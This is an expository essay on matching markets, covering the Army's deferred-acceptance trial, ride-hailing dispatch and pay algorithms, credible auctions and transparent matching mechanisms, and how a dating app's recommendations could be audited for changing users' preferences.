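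Screening also changes who is left to hire. Avery and colleagues randomly asked some applicants to record answers to interview questions without an interviewer present. This cut the share who continued with their application by 45 percentage points, from about 85%, while live online interviews cut it by 17 points. In a separate experiment, people expected more competition when interviews were recorded and thought these interviews less fair. Recruiters who used recorded interviews would choose from a different group of applicants, even if their criteria stayed the same.

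### Deferred acceptance in the US Army

The US Army matches officers to new posts through a clearinghouse, so it can directly observe the preferences each side reports. Davis, Greenberg and Jones (2023) ran a randomized trial there in late 2019 with 9,577 officers in 115 markets, each for one rank and occupation. Their paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of Deferred Acceptance*, appeared in *Econometrica* in March 2026.

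In some markets, personnel managers matched people by hand after looking at both sides' rankings, as the Army had always done. In the others, they first placed officers with special circumstances, such as a spouse in the Army, and then used deferred acceptance with the officers proposing. Afterward, they changed the results for about 5–10% of officers.

| | Matched by hand | Effect of deferred acceptance |
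|---|---|---|
| Officers with a claim to a better post | 9.6% | −3.2 points |
| Average position of the post on the officer's list | 7.9 | 1.3 places higher |
| Officers who said their ranking always reflected their true preferences | 24% | +2.4 points |
| Officers who said their first choice was truthful | 84% | +1.2 points (*p* = 0.061) |
| Officers still in the Army after one year | 93.4% | +1.1 points |

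An officer has a claim to a better post if he and the unit offering it would both rather have each other than their assigned matches. A stable matching leaves no such claims, but some remained because managers overrode deferred acceptance or did not use it. The effect on retention faded to an insignificant 0.3 points by the second year, and officers' performance did not detectably improve. In markets with inexperienced managers, however, deferred acceptance also led to more promotions.

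The procedure is strategy-proof for officers, but truthful reporting increased much less than that might suggest. Davis and colleagues think that officers and units were making deals. Under both systems, about 46% of matches paired an officer and a unit that had ranked each other first. Some units had several identical jobs, which officers had to rank separately. If a unit ranked an officer first for only one of them, the officer would have no reason to prefer that job to the others. But over 90% of such officers ranked that job first, more than twice as many as chance would produce. The Army's website may have helped them coordinate, because it told officers when a unit had ranked them for a job.

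Strategy-proofness assumes that the units' rankings don't depend on what officers tell them. Suppose an officer, Maya, values a post with unit P at 10, one with unit Q at 8 and any other at 2. P will take her with probability 0.3. If Q ranks her first whatever she says, she should rank P first and Q second, which gives her 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 8 = 8.6 on average. But suppose Q ranks her first only if she promises to rank Q first, and otherwise fills the post with someone else. Ranking P first then gives her 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 on average, while promising to rank Q first and doing so gives her 8. She will therefore rank Q first, and the records will show that she and Q both got their first choice, even though she preferred P.

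Such deals also make it harder to judge match quality. Officers in the deferred acceptance markets got posts higher on their lists, but those lists were partly the result of bargaining. Q's ranking is just as hard to interpret, because the unit may really prefer officers who are keen to come, or it may have given up a better officer to be sure of filling the post. The trial included a survey of officers' true preferences, but no similar survey of units was reported.

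Deferred acceptance had larger effects on truthfulness and retention in markets where units ranked fewer officers and probably talked to fewer of them. But experience with the system did not stop the deals. The Army adopted deferred acceptance everywhere after the trial, and in 2021 it made both sides agree not to ask about each other's rankings, but matches between mutual first choices still became more common. In the trial's deferred acceptance markets, 30% of officers who answered the final survey said their listed first choice was not their real one. In the corresponding markets, the share was 46% one year later and 38% two years later.

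### Asking both sides before and after

None of these trials asked both applicants and employers to rank the same possible partners before and after a system influenced them. The Edinburgh trial recorded three weeks of applicants' searches before the advice began, but nothing comparable for employers. The Army collected rankings from both sides, but only after they had spent weeks talking. The AI interview trials compared different applicants and did not track whether the same recruiters' standards changed over time.

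An employment service could fill this gap with modest additions to the Swedish design. Before showing any recommendations, it could ask job seekers to rate invented vacancies that state the pay, duties and chance of success. Recruiters would rate invented applicants whose descriptions state their skills and likelihood of accepting an offer. Stating these facts would rule out many changes in belief as the cause of any later change in ratings. The service would then show recommendations for several months, stop, and ask both groups to rate the same descriptions again a few months later.

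With 800 people in each group, a shift of 0.1 standard deviations would be twice its standard error. But the test should compare whole local markets, because recruiters' standards may depend on who else applies, and that would require more people. The Swedish researchers already had a suitable comparison. For the last five months of their trial, they excluded vacancies in about half of Sweden's local markets outside Stockholm from all recommendations.

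## How ride-hailing apps steer drivers and riders

Ride-hailing companies match drivers with riders and set the price. DiDi, the largest Chinese company, and Lyft, an American one, have published detailed accounts of how their software learns to assign drivers to trips. Neither system tracks what drivers or riders want. The companies influence people through other parts of the app, such as pay offers, bonuses, maps and discounts. These tools change people's behavior, but there is little evidence that they change either drivers' or riders' preferences.

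### Short matches at prices the company sets

A rider opens the app, sees a price and an estimated wait, and decides whether to request a trip. The company then offers the trip to a driver, who can accept or decline. The match usually lasts less than an hour, after which both people can match again. A ride-hailing company therefore doesn't lose customers by matching them well, as a dating platform can. But it has a stake in how little pay drivers will accept and how high a price or long a wait riders will tolerate, because the same people make these decisions repeatedly.

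Drivers also choose when to work. *Spatio-Temporal Pricing for Ridesharing Platforms* (Ma, Fang and Parkes, 2018) cites research showing that the minimum pay Uber drivers will work for varies considerably over time. A driver who accepts a low-paying trip on Tuesday morning may refuse the same trip on Friday night, so a platform can't infer much about a driver's lasting preferences from one acceptance.

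The least a driver will accept also depends on what he could earn otherwise. Suppose a 20-minute trip costs Omar £3 in fuel and wear, and he expects to earn £6 after costs in those 20 minutes if he waits for another trip. He will turn down anything below £9. If more drivers then join the app and his waits get longer, he might expect to earn only £4 after costs, and he will accept £7. He now takes an £8 trip he would have refused before, although he likes driving no more than he did.

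### How a learned dispatcher values a trip

The simplest way to assign trips is to send the nearest driver to each rider. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of how this goes wrong. Driver A is three minutes from Rider 1 and Driver B is two minutes away, so B gets the trip. A minute later, Rider 2 requests a trip and is five minutes from Driver B but ten from Driver A. The two pickups take 12 minutes in total, whereas the opposite assignment would have taken 8.

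Lyft gathers ride requests for a few seconds and assigns them to drivers together. Its machine-learning dispatch system, which it introduced everywhere in 2021, also accounts for where each trip will leave the driver.

1. The software estimates how much an available driver at each place and time will earn over the next few hours. If one driver who starts in Oakland at 7 a.m. earns $300 before logging off and another earns $150, the value of being there at that time is $225.
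2. Every few seconds, it scores the possible pairs of waiting riders and available drivers.
3. It chooses the set of pairs with the highest total score, giving each driver at most one rider.
4. It compares the results with its estimates and adjusts them.

The score for a pair is

*r* + (1 − *p*) × [*γ*ᵈ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)]

Here *r* is the expected fare and *p* is the chance that someone cancels. *V*(*s*) is the value of the driver's current place and time, and *V*(*s*′) is the value of the place and time where the trip ends. The factor *γ* makes later earnings count slightly less, and *d* is the length of the trip.

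The table shows two possible trips for a driver at a station where the value is $60, ignoring cancellations and the discount for time.

| Destination | Fare | Value on arrival | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet suburb | $20 | $35 | 20 + 35 − 60 = −$5 |
| City center | $14 | $55 | 14 + 55 − 60 = +$9 |

The trip to the center has the lower fare but the higher score, because the driver will probably find another passenger there. If the driver takes it, the fare and the value on arrival add up to $69, which is $9 more than the estimate for the station. With a learning rate of 0.1, the software raises the station's estimate by a tenth of that difference, to $60.90. The estimate falls again when drivers wait at the station without getting a passenger.

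Lyft tested the dispatcher by switching it on and off for a month in all its markets. With the new system on, the share of requests for which Lyft couldn't find a driver fell by 13% and rider cancellations fell by 3%. Azagirre and colleagues, most of whom worked at Lyft, estimate that the change brings in more than $30 million a year.

*Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes DiDi's version, which works in much the same way. It calculates a score by combining the fare, the change in value and a penalty for things like a distant pickup, then multiplying the total by the chance that the trip will go ahead. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), drivers' income rose by 1.342% in a two-week test in five cities. Most of the gains were in the larger cities, while the smallest markets saw no improvement or slight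 losses.

### What the dispatcher leaves out

In both systems, the reward is money from fares. DiDi's software describes a driver only by location, and Lyft's adds the time and local supply and demand. Neither includes how tired a driver is, what pay she would accept or how she responded to earlier trips. One driver in Lyft's Oakland example may have earned $150 because she preferred to go home early, but the software only averages her earnings with everyone else's.

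The dispatch software accounts for people's willingness only through the predicted chance that they will complete the trip. Raising that chance from 0.6 to 0.9 would raise a pair's score at DiDi by half, so the objective favors willing people. But the software can only choose among pairs. To learn that a run of good trips makes a new driver less demanding later, it would need a record of which trips each driver had received. If drivers in one district became more willing, the district's estimated value would rise, but the software could not trace the increase to its earlier assignments.

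DiDi also excludes some reactions to pay from the learning process. Bonuses and surge prices (temporary increases when demand exceeds supply) can distort fares, so the software learns from a running average of prices in each area. A newer DiDi system (Yue, Liu and colleagues, 2024) combines predictions of people's behavior with the assignment of trips. That could help it choose people who are likely to accept, which is different from making them more likely to accept.

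An operator could still unintentionally select a dispatcher that changes people's tastes, as in the simulations where repeated selection favored learners that influenced their surroundings. The companies' tests make this less likely. DiDi alternated its old and new systems every three hours, and Lyft also switched back and forth, so the same people experienced both systems within days. Any slow change in their tastes would have affected the results for both systems, giving the new one little advantage. For the same reason, these tests could not have revealed such a change.

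### Messages that keep drivers on the road

The best-known attempts to influence drivers came from people designing the app. *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries* (Rosenblat and Stark, 2016), a nine-month study of Uber drivers' experiences, found that Uber had significant indirect control over drivers it promoted as independent entrepreneurs. Its tools included maps that marked areas of high demand in color. A driver who followed the map might arrive after the surge had ended.

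In April 2017, the *New York Times* reporter Noam Scheiber described how Uber used ideas from psychology and video games to keep drivers working. When one driver tried to log off, the app showed that he was $10 short of making $330, and he had to confirm that he wanted to stop. Uber also offered drivers their next trip before the current one ended, which Scheiber compared to a streaming service starting the next episode automatically. Uber added a pause button after drivers complained that they couldn't take a break. A company spokesman said that drivers could stop at any time and that the decision was entirely theirs.

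A map of demand changes drivers' beliefs, even if it leaves out how many other drivers are heading to the same place. Offering the next trip early, as Lyft often does too, reduces drivers' unpaid time, but it also means they have to act to stop working rather than to continue. Both practices are steering, but the message about $330 is harder to classify, because the figure has no special importance and the driver probably knew roughly how much he had earned. If such messages work, it is mainly by making him briefly more willing to drive.

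### Earnings targets and habits

Economists have long debated whether drivers work toward a daily income target. A driver who always stops at $240 works 8 hours when she earns $30 an hour and 10 hours when she earns $24. If most drivers behaved like this, a company could get them to work longer by paying them less, and it might gain even more by persuading them to raise their targets.

Henry Farber's 2015 study, which used records of all New York City taxi trips over five years, found that drivers generally worked more when they could earn more. Colin Camerer and colleagues had reported in 1997 that the city's taxi drivers tended to stop early on good days. Ma and colleagues cite an analysis of Uber trips in several American cities, which found that surge pricing brought more drivers onto the road when prices were high. This evidence suggests that cutting pay is a poor way to get most drivers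 to work longer.

Earnings targets may still matter to some drivers at some times. Neil Thakral and Linh Tô found in 2021 that taxi drivers' decisions to stop work depended more on recent earnings than on earnings from earlier in the shift, which they explain with a target that adjusts during the day. A target that changes within hours is closer to a temporary willingness to work than to a lasting preference, and a message at the end of a shift could affect it without having any effect the next morning.

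Repeated nudges might instead create a habit, which can be tested by stopping them and seeing whether the behavior continues. In a 2009 study, Gary Charness and Uri Gneezy paid students to go to the gym and found that they kept going more often after the payments ended. Dan Acland and Matthew Levy later found a similar effect, but it had mostly faded after the winter vacation. A ride-hailing company could run the same test by giving some drivers goals and bonuses for two months, then putting them back on the same terms as other drivers and comparing the two groups' hours. The studies of driver pay do not include such a test.

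### Pay that varies from trip to trip

Ride-hailing companies once paid drivers by time and distance. Under upfront pricing, an algorithm calculates an offer for each trip, which the driver sees before accepting or declining. Amos Toh of Human Rights Watch warned in The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022) that such a system could learn the lowest rate a driver would take. He added, "We don't have any evidence that Uber is doing this." Uber did not answer The Markup's questions about how the algorithm worked.

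In a February 2024 call with investors, Uber's chief executive said the company was working on targeting trips to drivers according to their preferences or behavior, and "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver" (quoted in Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025, *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*). His remarks describe learning what drivers will accept. They don't show that Uber offers two drivers different pay for the same trip, or that it tries to change drivers' preferences.

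A ride-hailing company would profit from learning the lowest pay each driver will accept. Suppose a rider pays £20 and the company can offer the driver £10 or £13.

| | Chance of accepting £10 | Chance of accepting £13 | Company's expected share at £10 | Company's expected share at £13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | 0.80 | 0.95 | £8.00 | £6.65 |
| Petra | 0.50 | 0.90 | £5.00 | £6.30 |

The company earns more by offering Omar £10 and Petra £13. If Omar knew this, he might turn down some trips he wanted. The least he would accept is £7, so he gives up £3 each time he refuses £10. If three refusals led the algorithm to offer him £13, he would recover the loss after three more trips. His refusals would misrepresent his preferences, and an algorithm that treated them as sincere would infer that he had become choosier.

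Some drivers told Binns and colleagues that they accepted bad trips because they suspected the app of withholding work after a refusal. The researchers found that drivers whose hourly pay had held up tended to accept slightly more trips, but this doesn't show that accepting more trips protected their pay.

Binns and colleagues worked with a drivers' organization to obtain Uber's records, using drivers' right to their personal data under British and European law. The records cover more than 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers from 2016 to 2024. Uber introduced trip-by-trip pricing in London in early 2023 and elsewhere in Britain by that summer. The table compares average pay in the years before and after this change, adjusted for inflation but without deducting costs such as fuel and insurance.

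| | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour, including time waiting for a trip | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Pay per hour, excluding time waiting for a trip | £37.01 | £35.91 |

The two rows imply that the share of working time drivers spent on trips or driving to pickups fell from about 60% to about 53%. If that share had stayed the same, pay including waiting time would have fallen only to about £21.50, so most of the decline in pay came from longer waits. As with Omar, longer waits can make drivers accept worse offers without changing their preferences.

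Of 114 drivers who worked throughout both years, 93 earned less per hour after the new pricing began. The study can't show that the pricing caused this, because demand and the number of drivers also changed. Drivers said Uber had recruited many newcomers, which would make all drivers wait longer for trips under any pay system.

Uber's average share of fares remained at 25%, consistent with its statement that its share had been stable for years. But the median share rose from 25% to 29%, and Uber took a larger share of more expensive trips. Over a slightly longer period, the amount it kept for each hour drivers spent on trips rose by 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70.

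The new system also made drivers' past experience a less useful guide to pay. Binns and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict the pay for a trip from more than 60 details, such as its length and the time of day. A model trained on 2022 trips predicted 2023 pay very poorly, but one trained on 2023 trips predicted 2024 pay about as well as such models had before the change. Drivers could therefore relearn what a trip should pay, but until they did, they might accept poor offers because they could no longer recognize a good one.

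American studies have found larger shares. Len Sherman of Columbia Business School examined about 50,000 trips by three drivers in Dallas, Miami and Tampa and found that Uber now keeps more than half of the fare on some rides, according to The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup*. Uber had already called his earlier, lower estimates "wildly and historically misleading," according to San Francisco Public Press' *Drivers Protest Uber’s Black Box Fare System*. Three drivers are too few to establish a national figure, but in 2026 Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* also reported high shares for Uber and Lyft, from 43% to 49.5%. Uber says its share is around 20%, and Lyft says its own is well below 30%. Much of the gap comes from insurance, which the companies subtract before calculating their share.

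Drivers' pay can rise even when the company takes a larger share. Gridwise's *Inside the Q2 2026 Rideshare Economy* reports that average gross pay per trip reached a record $15.78 in the second quarter of 2026, up 7.6% in a year, and that bonus pay rose 18.2%. If years of nudges had made drivers content to work for less, companies might need fewer bonuses, although they could also be spending more because demand is growing.

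### What riders see

Surge prices also steer riders by signaling that cars are scarce and giving them a reason to wait, walk or take the bus. When Uber's surge pricing failed in New York on New Year's Eve 2014, waits grew much longer and the company completed a much smaller share of requests, according to a study that Ma and colleagues cite. By steering some riders away, surge pricing had helped those who most wanted a car to get one.

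Discounts are more open to abuse. In March and April 2026, Consumer Reports had 174 volunteers check prices on dozens of American routes at nearly the same time. Across 30 routes, the median gap between the lowest and highest groups of prices was 42.4%, after corrections for errors that Uber pointed out. On one Florida route, a volunteer saw a price of $65.95 beside a crossed-out $82.08, but forty others saw prices within a few cents of $65.95. Consumer Reports judged that 12.4% of the advertised discounts were fake in this way.

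Uber and Lyft deny offering fake discounts and say that prices vary from moment to moment with conditions. They say they use personal data to target promotions but not to set base fares. Lyft's patents describe a score for a rider's willingness to pay more, though this doesn't show that Lyft uses such a score. Consumer Reports could not see how many drivers were available, so it could not determine how much of the price variation came from ordinary changes in supply.

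A crossed-out price changes what riders believe a trip normally costs. Few people take the same trip often enough to know, so $65.95 looks like a bargain beside $82.08. Believing that $82.08 is the usual price could make a rider more willing to pay high prices next time, even if she values the trip no more than before. To detect a change in taste, an experimenter would have to tell riders the usual price before asking what they would pay.

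The available evidence on repeated exposure suggests that high prices and long waits discourage riders. Fares rose nearly 10% on average in 2025, and most riders in a survey said they were cutting back, according to Business Insider's *The cost of Uber and Lyft rides rose nearly 10% last year* (2026). Azagirre and colleagues warn that temporary price increases may make some riders avoid Lyft in the future. Basil Halperin and colleagues, who ran an experiment with 1.5 million Uber riders after late trips, estimated that a bad delay reduced a rider's later spending by 5–10%.

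Those riders may have concluded that Uber was unreliable, which is a change in belief. Uber's waiting-time estimates also affect what riders believe. A rider who waits ten minutes is more disappointed after expecting five than after expecting twelve. An app that shows optimistic estimates may therefore win more requests today but lose riders later. Optimizing over a longer horizon would discourage such estimates, as it might discourage exaggerated compatibility scores.

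People can permanently change how they travel because they discover a better option, even if their preferences stay the same. When a strike closed parts of the London Underground for two days in 2014, many commuters had to try new routes. About one in twenty kept their new route afterwards, apparently because it was better. A rider who tries the bus during a surge and never returns to the app may likewise have found that the bus suits them better.

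Other riders keep paying because they have no good alternative. Gretchen Forsyth, a 75-year-old woman near Las Vegas who is legally blind, told Consumer Reports that she felt "trapped" by the lack of other reliable transportation. A model given only her trip history might classify her as a rider who doesn't mind the price.

### Prices that make every trip worth accepting

Some steering is necessary only because prices are badly set. Ma and colleagues give the example of a driver near a stadium ten minutes before the Super Bowl ends. Under a simple pricing rule based only on current demand, she can get a trip worth at most 20 and would end the evening with no more than 5 after her costs. She is right to decline and wait for the crowd, because she can then get a trip worth 50 and end with 25. The company might respond by hiding information or penalizing refusals.

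Their alternative plans the whole period at once. It finds the set of trips that maximizes total value to riders minus costs to drivers, then sets a price for each combination of origin, destination and starting time. These prices account for what a driver could earn by waiting and what she could earn after reaching the destination. Drivers who start at the same place and time end up equally well off, whichever trips they get. If anyone deviates from the plan, the system calculates a new one.

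Under this rule, accepting every assigned trip is a driver's best choice at every point, provided the other drivers also accept theirs. This is weaker than strategy-proofness, which would make accepting the best choice whatever the other drivers did. Ma and colleagues prove that no mechanism can be strategy-proof and also keep the other economic properties of their own.

The model makes strong assumptions. It assumes that everyone has complete information about supply and demand. Each rider wants one trip at one time, places a fixed value on it and doesn't care who drives. Drivers all have the same costs, will work until the end of the period and have no preference among locations or passengers. A real driver who wants to finish near home could therefore have good reason to refuse a trip that would be worth accepting under these assumptions.

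The operator can also reshape drivers' preferences without breaking the guarantee. Suppose two drivers are available for one rider, and each needs at least 10 to cover the expenses and effort of the trip. Competition sets the price at 10. If the operator then gets both drivers to mind the effort less, so that they would accept 7, the price falls to 7. Accepting is still the best choice by the drivers' new preferences, but whoever takes the trip is 3 worse off by the old ones.

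In this mechanism, however, drivers receive everything that riders pay, so the rider gets the whole benefit and the operator has no direct financial reason to make drivers less demanding. A fixed commission also limits that incentive. If Uber takes 25% of a £20 fare, it earns £5 whatever the driver would have settled for, and it gains from her lower standards only if they lead to more trips. Since 2023, Uber has set British riders' prices and drivers' pay separately, so when a driver will accept less for the same trip, the company can keep the difference.

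## Matching rules the operator cannot secretly break

Strategy-proofness protects people only if the operator follows the rules it announced. Most people can't check this, because they see neither the other participants' rankings nor the calculation. Economists have asked which rules an operator could break without anyone noticing. Deviations from deferred acceptance are hard to hide if everyone can see the whole matching, but easier to hide if people see only their own match, as they do on a dating app. Even an operator that follows every rule can influence the preferences people report.

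### Cheating in an auction

In a second-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose the top two bids are $100 and $80. The winner should pay $80, but the auctioneer gains an extra $19 by pretending that somebody else bid $99 and charging her that amount. She can't tell because she never saw the other bids, and the losers can't tell because they learn only that they lost.

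Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, call an auction credible if the auctioneer can't gain by breaking the rules in a way that no individual bidder could detect. They quote a Connecticut auctioneer who admitted charging a trusting customer his full bid on every lot, even when the next bid was much lower.

Other auction formats remove this temptation but have drawbacks. In a first-price auction, the winner pays her own bid, so the auctioneer has nothing to exaggerate. But bidders then gain by bidding less than the item is worth to them, so the auction isn't strategy-proof. In an ascending auction, the price rises until one bidder is left. This format is strategy-proof, and it is credible because an auctioneer who invents a rival bid risks losing the real bidder, but it takes many rounds. Akbarpour and Li prove that, under standard assumptions, an auction that maximizes revenue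 can have any two of three properties (taking each bid only once, being strategy-proof and being credible), but not all three.

*Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (Lovén, Gujar and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for markets in shared computing capacity. It describes two ways around the problem. One is to make bids public, or to lock them in and reveal them later. The other is to remove the operator's financial interest in the payments, but this fails if the operator owns even a small stake in a seller.

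Akbarpour and Li also describe a middleman who passes a seller's price to a buyer for a 10% commission. If the seller asks £15, the middleman can quote £20 and keep the extra £5, and neither side will know unless they compare prices. Uber sets British fares and drivers' pay separately, so it can keep such a difference without breaking any rule.

### Safe deviations in matching

Matching often involves no prices, but operators can still favor people or make mistakes. In 2015, school officials in Washington, D.C., let seven politically connected families bypass the public-school lottery. In 2020, new software in Gothenburg, Sweden, miscalculated distances to schools and assigned nearly 450 pupils incorrectly.

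Two definitions from the auction work carry over. Suppose the operator announces a mechanism φ, participants report the rankings *P*, and the operator then imposes a matching *μ* that differs from φ(*P*). Participant *i* has an innocent explanation if there are rankings *P*′₋ᵢ that the others might have reported for which

what *i* sees under *μ* = what *i* would see under φ(*P*ᵢ, *P*′₋ᵢ)

An operator's departure from the matching rule is a safe deviation if every participant has an innocent explanation for it. These explanations can contradict each other because each participant knows only her own report.

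Möller (2026), in *Transparent matching mechanisms*, calls a mechanism transparent if it has no safe deviations, whatever the operator's motive. Deferred acceptance generally fails this test. In the earlier example, worker A1 wants client B1 and worker A2 wants client B2, but B1 prefers A2 and B2 prefers A1. Everyone knows the clients' rankings and sees the final matches. If the workers propose, each should get their first choice. The operator secretly gives the clients their first choices instead, matching A1 with B2 and A2 with B1. A1 can explain this by supposing that A2 also wanted B1, who prefers A2. A2 can likewise suppose that A1 wanted B2. Both are wrong, but they would have to compare their preference lists to find out.

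Möller proves that a strategy-proof mechanism that is stable or efficient is transparent only if it is a dictatorship. (A matching is efficient if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse.) In a dictatorship, participants take turns choosing from what is left. Each can work out what remained when her turn came, and would notice if she didn't get her favorite of those options. Deferred acceptance is a dictatorship only if every employer ranks the applicants in the same order.

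However, announcing deferred acceptance commits the operator to stability. If a matching is unstable, some applicant would rather work for an employer that has a free place or has hired someone it ranks below her. She knows her own preferences, how the employer ranks applicants and whom it hired. Deferred acceptance could not have produced that result whatever the others reported, so she can tell that the operator broke the rule. If the matching is stable, no applicant can detect a deviation, because everyone else may have got their first choice, and deferred acceptance would then have produced what she sees.

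Nobody can check efficiency alone in this way. In top trading cycles, another strategy-proof mechanism, each employer gives a claim to the applicant it ranks highest, and applicants can trade their claims. Suppose Ana has a claim to job X and Cleo has a claim to job Y, but each prefers the other's. If the operator blocks the trade, each can assume that the other wanted to keep her own claim.

### When people see only their own match

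*Credibility in School Choice* (Sirguiado and Xie, August 2026) studies how a mechanism's credibility depends on what people can see. In the paper, a mechanism is credible if the operator has no safe deviation, meaning a departure from the rules that no participant can detect, that benefits at least one student. If students know the schools' rankings and see the whole assignment, student-proposing deferred acceptance is the only mechanism that is both stable and credible. Students would notice an unstable assignment, so the operator can only switch to another stable one. Deferred acceptance already gives every student the best place she could have in any stable assignment, so switching would benefit no student.

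Sirguiado and Xie prove that if students see only their own places, the operator has a safe deviation from deferred acceptance in every market where it has one from top trading cycles, and in some others too. In the opening example of Ana, Ben and Cleo, it has one only from deferred acceptance. Employer X ranks Ana first, then Ben, then Cleo, while employer Y ranks Cleo first, then Ana, then Ben.

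| | Applicant's ranking | Announced result | After a secret swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Y, X, Z | X | Y |
| Ben | X, Y, Z | Z | Z |
| Cleo | X, Y, Z | Y | X |

The operator announces deferred acceptance but swaps Ana's and Cleo's jobs. Both get their first choice, so they have no reason to be suspicious. Only Ben has grounds to object, because X hired Cleo even though it ranks him above her. He will catch the operator if he can see who works at X, but not if he sees only his own job, because he would have been sent to Z anyway. The operator can therefore hide the swap by showing Ben only his own job, even if Ana and Cleo can see everything.

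If the operator had announced top trading cycles, Ana and Cleo would have traded claims, so the announced rule would have produced the swap. X ranks Ana first, so she knows she can't do worse than X, and Cleo likewise knows she can't do worse than Y. The only change the operator could hide would be to undo their trade, which would benefit neither of them.

The swap doesn't harm Ben, but it hurts both employers, who each lose their first choice. Sirguiado and Xie don't count this harm because they study schools, whose rankings usually reflect priority rules based on, for example, where a student lives. Employers and dating-app users have interests of their own. The definition also ignores the secret switch that gave both clients their first choices, because that switch benefits neither worker. An operator paid by employers would have the most reason to make that switch, so a mechanism that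 is credible by this definition can still leave applicants unprotected.

Many school systems break ties by lottery and tell students only their own numbers. Sirguiado and Xie show that deferred acceptance is then no longer credible, even if everyone sees the whole assignment. If X had ranked Ben and Cleo equally, Ben couldn't tell whether Cleo had drawn a better number or the operator had favored her.

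### Hinge's use of Gale–Shapley

Dating apps give their users even less information. Hinge has made the most explicit claim to use deferred acceptance. Engadget's *Hinge uses AI to suggest a 'most compatible' date every day* (2018) reported that Hinge had launched Most Compatible, a feature that combined the Gale–Shapley algorithm with machine learning. In Punkee's *Hinge Has Revealed How Their ‘Most Compatible’ Actually Works*, Logan Ury, then Hinge's director of relationship science, explained that the feature learned each user's type from the likes they sent and received, then paired users who were likely to be interested in each other.

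*Hinge's CEO insists the app doesn't have an 'attractiveness score'* (Ventresca, 2024) reports a similar account from a spokesperson and describes the method as a variation of Gale–Shapley. Hinge's more recent explanation of its recommendations describes a deep-learning system introduced in 2025 and doesn't mention Gale–Shapley. Most Compatible still offers one person a day, and the suggestion expires after 24 hours. It is unclear whether Hinge still uses deferred acceptance.

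Even if it does, the theorems give Hinge's users little protection, because the app works from estimated rankings. Suppose Nora would rank Sam above Tom, but the model estimates the opposite and the app suggests Tom. The pairing could be stable under the estimated rankings but not under people's real ones. Nora can't tell whether the model got her ranking wrong, whether Sam was paired with someone he liked more, or whether Hinge had its own reasons to show her Tom. Almost any suggestion has an innocent explanation, and Hinge hasn't published its rule in enough detail for anyone to say what would count as breaking it.

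Most Compatible also accounts for only a small part of what users see. Hinge's founder, Justin McLeod, told Ventresca that another feed, Standouts, gives more weight to whether the user will like someone than to whether that person will like the user back. To contact a Standout, a user sends a Rose. Users got one free each week, and three more cost about $10. Hinge does this openly, so it isn't a secret deviation, but the feed can favor quite different pairs from those in a stable matching. McLeod denied that the algorithm steers people towards paid accounts, arguing that Hinge grows faster when users go on more dates.

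A school system can let students check for stability without revealing who went where. Möller shows that it's enough for each student to know her own scores and the lowest score each school accepted. A dating app has no equivalent, because every user ranks people differently and nobody publishes a cutoff. Möller also cites related work showing that detecting a deviation from deferred acceptance often requires everyone's information. On a dating app, only an auditor with access to the operator's records could detect one.

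### Keeping the rule while changing the rankings

An auditor with every record could confirm that the matches followed from the rankings, but could not tell whether the operator had influenced the rankings. Suppose the operator in the three-person example wants Cleo to work at X, and everyone can see every record. Ben would catch a secret swap, so before anyone submits a ranking, the operator persuades X that Cleo is better than Ben.

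Deferred acceptance then produces the swap without cheating, as the opening example showed. Ben can see Cleo at X, but X now ranks her above him, so he has no complaint under the rules. The operator could also have persuaded Ben to like Z best, which would produce the same result and give all three applicants their first choice.

*Strategyproofness-Exposing Mechanism Descriptions* (Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas, 2023) explains deferred acceptance in a way that helps locate the gap. Each applicant gets her favorite employer from a menu that depends only on what everyone else reports. We find Cleo's menu by running the procedure without her, with the employers proposing. X hires Ben, Y hires Ana and Z hires nobody. Cleo's menu contains every employer that has a free place or prefers her to the person it hired.

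At first, her menu is Y and Z. Once X prefers her to Ben, it also includes X. Strategy-proofness holds because her own report can't change the menu, and an honest report gets her the best item on it. But an operator can change the menu by influencing other people, or influence which item she picks. The theorems about safe deviations don't protect against this, because they also take people's reported rankings as given.

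Operators sometimes openly try to widen what people will accept. Hinge advises users to keep their preferences flexible, because a small change to an age range or distance can lead to more matches. That may be good advice, and a user who follows it may only be changing her filters. But if she does come to want different people, checking her matches against her new settings would not reveal this.

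### Measuring preferences before and after

An audit of the rankings themselves would have to start before people use the matchmaker. The before-and-after test suggested for Sweden's employment service could be adapted to a dating app as follows.

1. Before new users see any recommendations, people on both sides rank the same invented profiles and mark which they would prefer to no match. An outside auditor keeps the answers, so the operator can't train its system on them.
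2. The auditor randomly chooses whole cities in which the app doesn't personalize recommendations. Users there see people who meet their filters, with the most recently active first.
3. After three months, the other cities in the audit switch to this version too, for another month, so that passing moods have time to fade.
4. Both sides rank the profiles again, along with some new ones, and the auditor compares the changes in the two groups of cities.

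Like Rios and colleagues' tests, the audit needs whole cities because users influence one another. The table shows invented results. The first four columns give the share of profiles that people prefer to having no match. The last column gives the share of pairs who would accept each other after the audit, assuming their decisions are independent.

| | Men, before | Men, after | Women, before | Women, after | Pairs, after |
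|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 40% | 46% | 30% | 35% | 16.1% |
| Not personalized | 40% | 43% | 30% | 31% | 13.3% |

Both groups became more accepting, perhaps just from using a dating app. Personalization increased men's acceptance by a further 3 percentage points and women's by 4, and raised the share of willing pairs by 2.8 points. An auditor who measured only the men's change and assumed the women's was the same everywhere would attribute only 0.9 of those 2.8 points to personalization.

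Suppose the audit covers 40 cities, 20 of each kind, with 200 people on each side of the market in every city. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, and local events add a standard deviation of 2 points to the city averages, a difference of about 1.5 points between the two kinds of city, on either side of the market, would be twice its standard error. Adding cities would reduce the standard error more effectively than surveying more people in each one. Even ten times as many people per city would reduce it by only about a sixth, because local events would still differ between cities.

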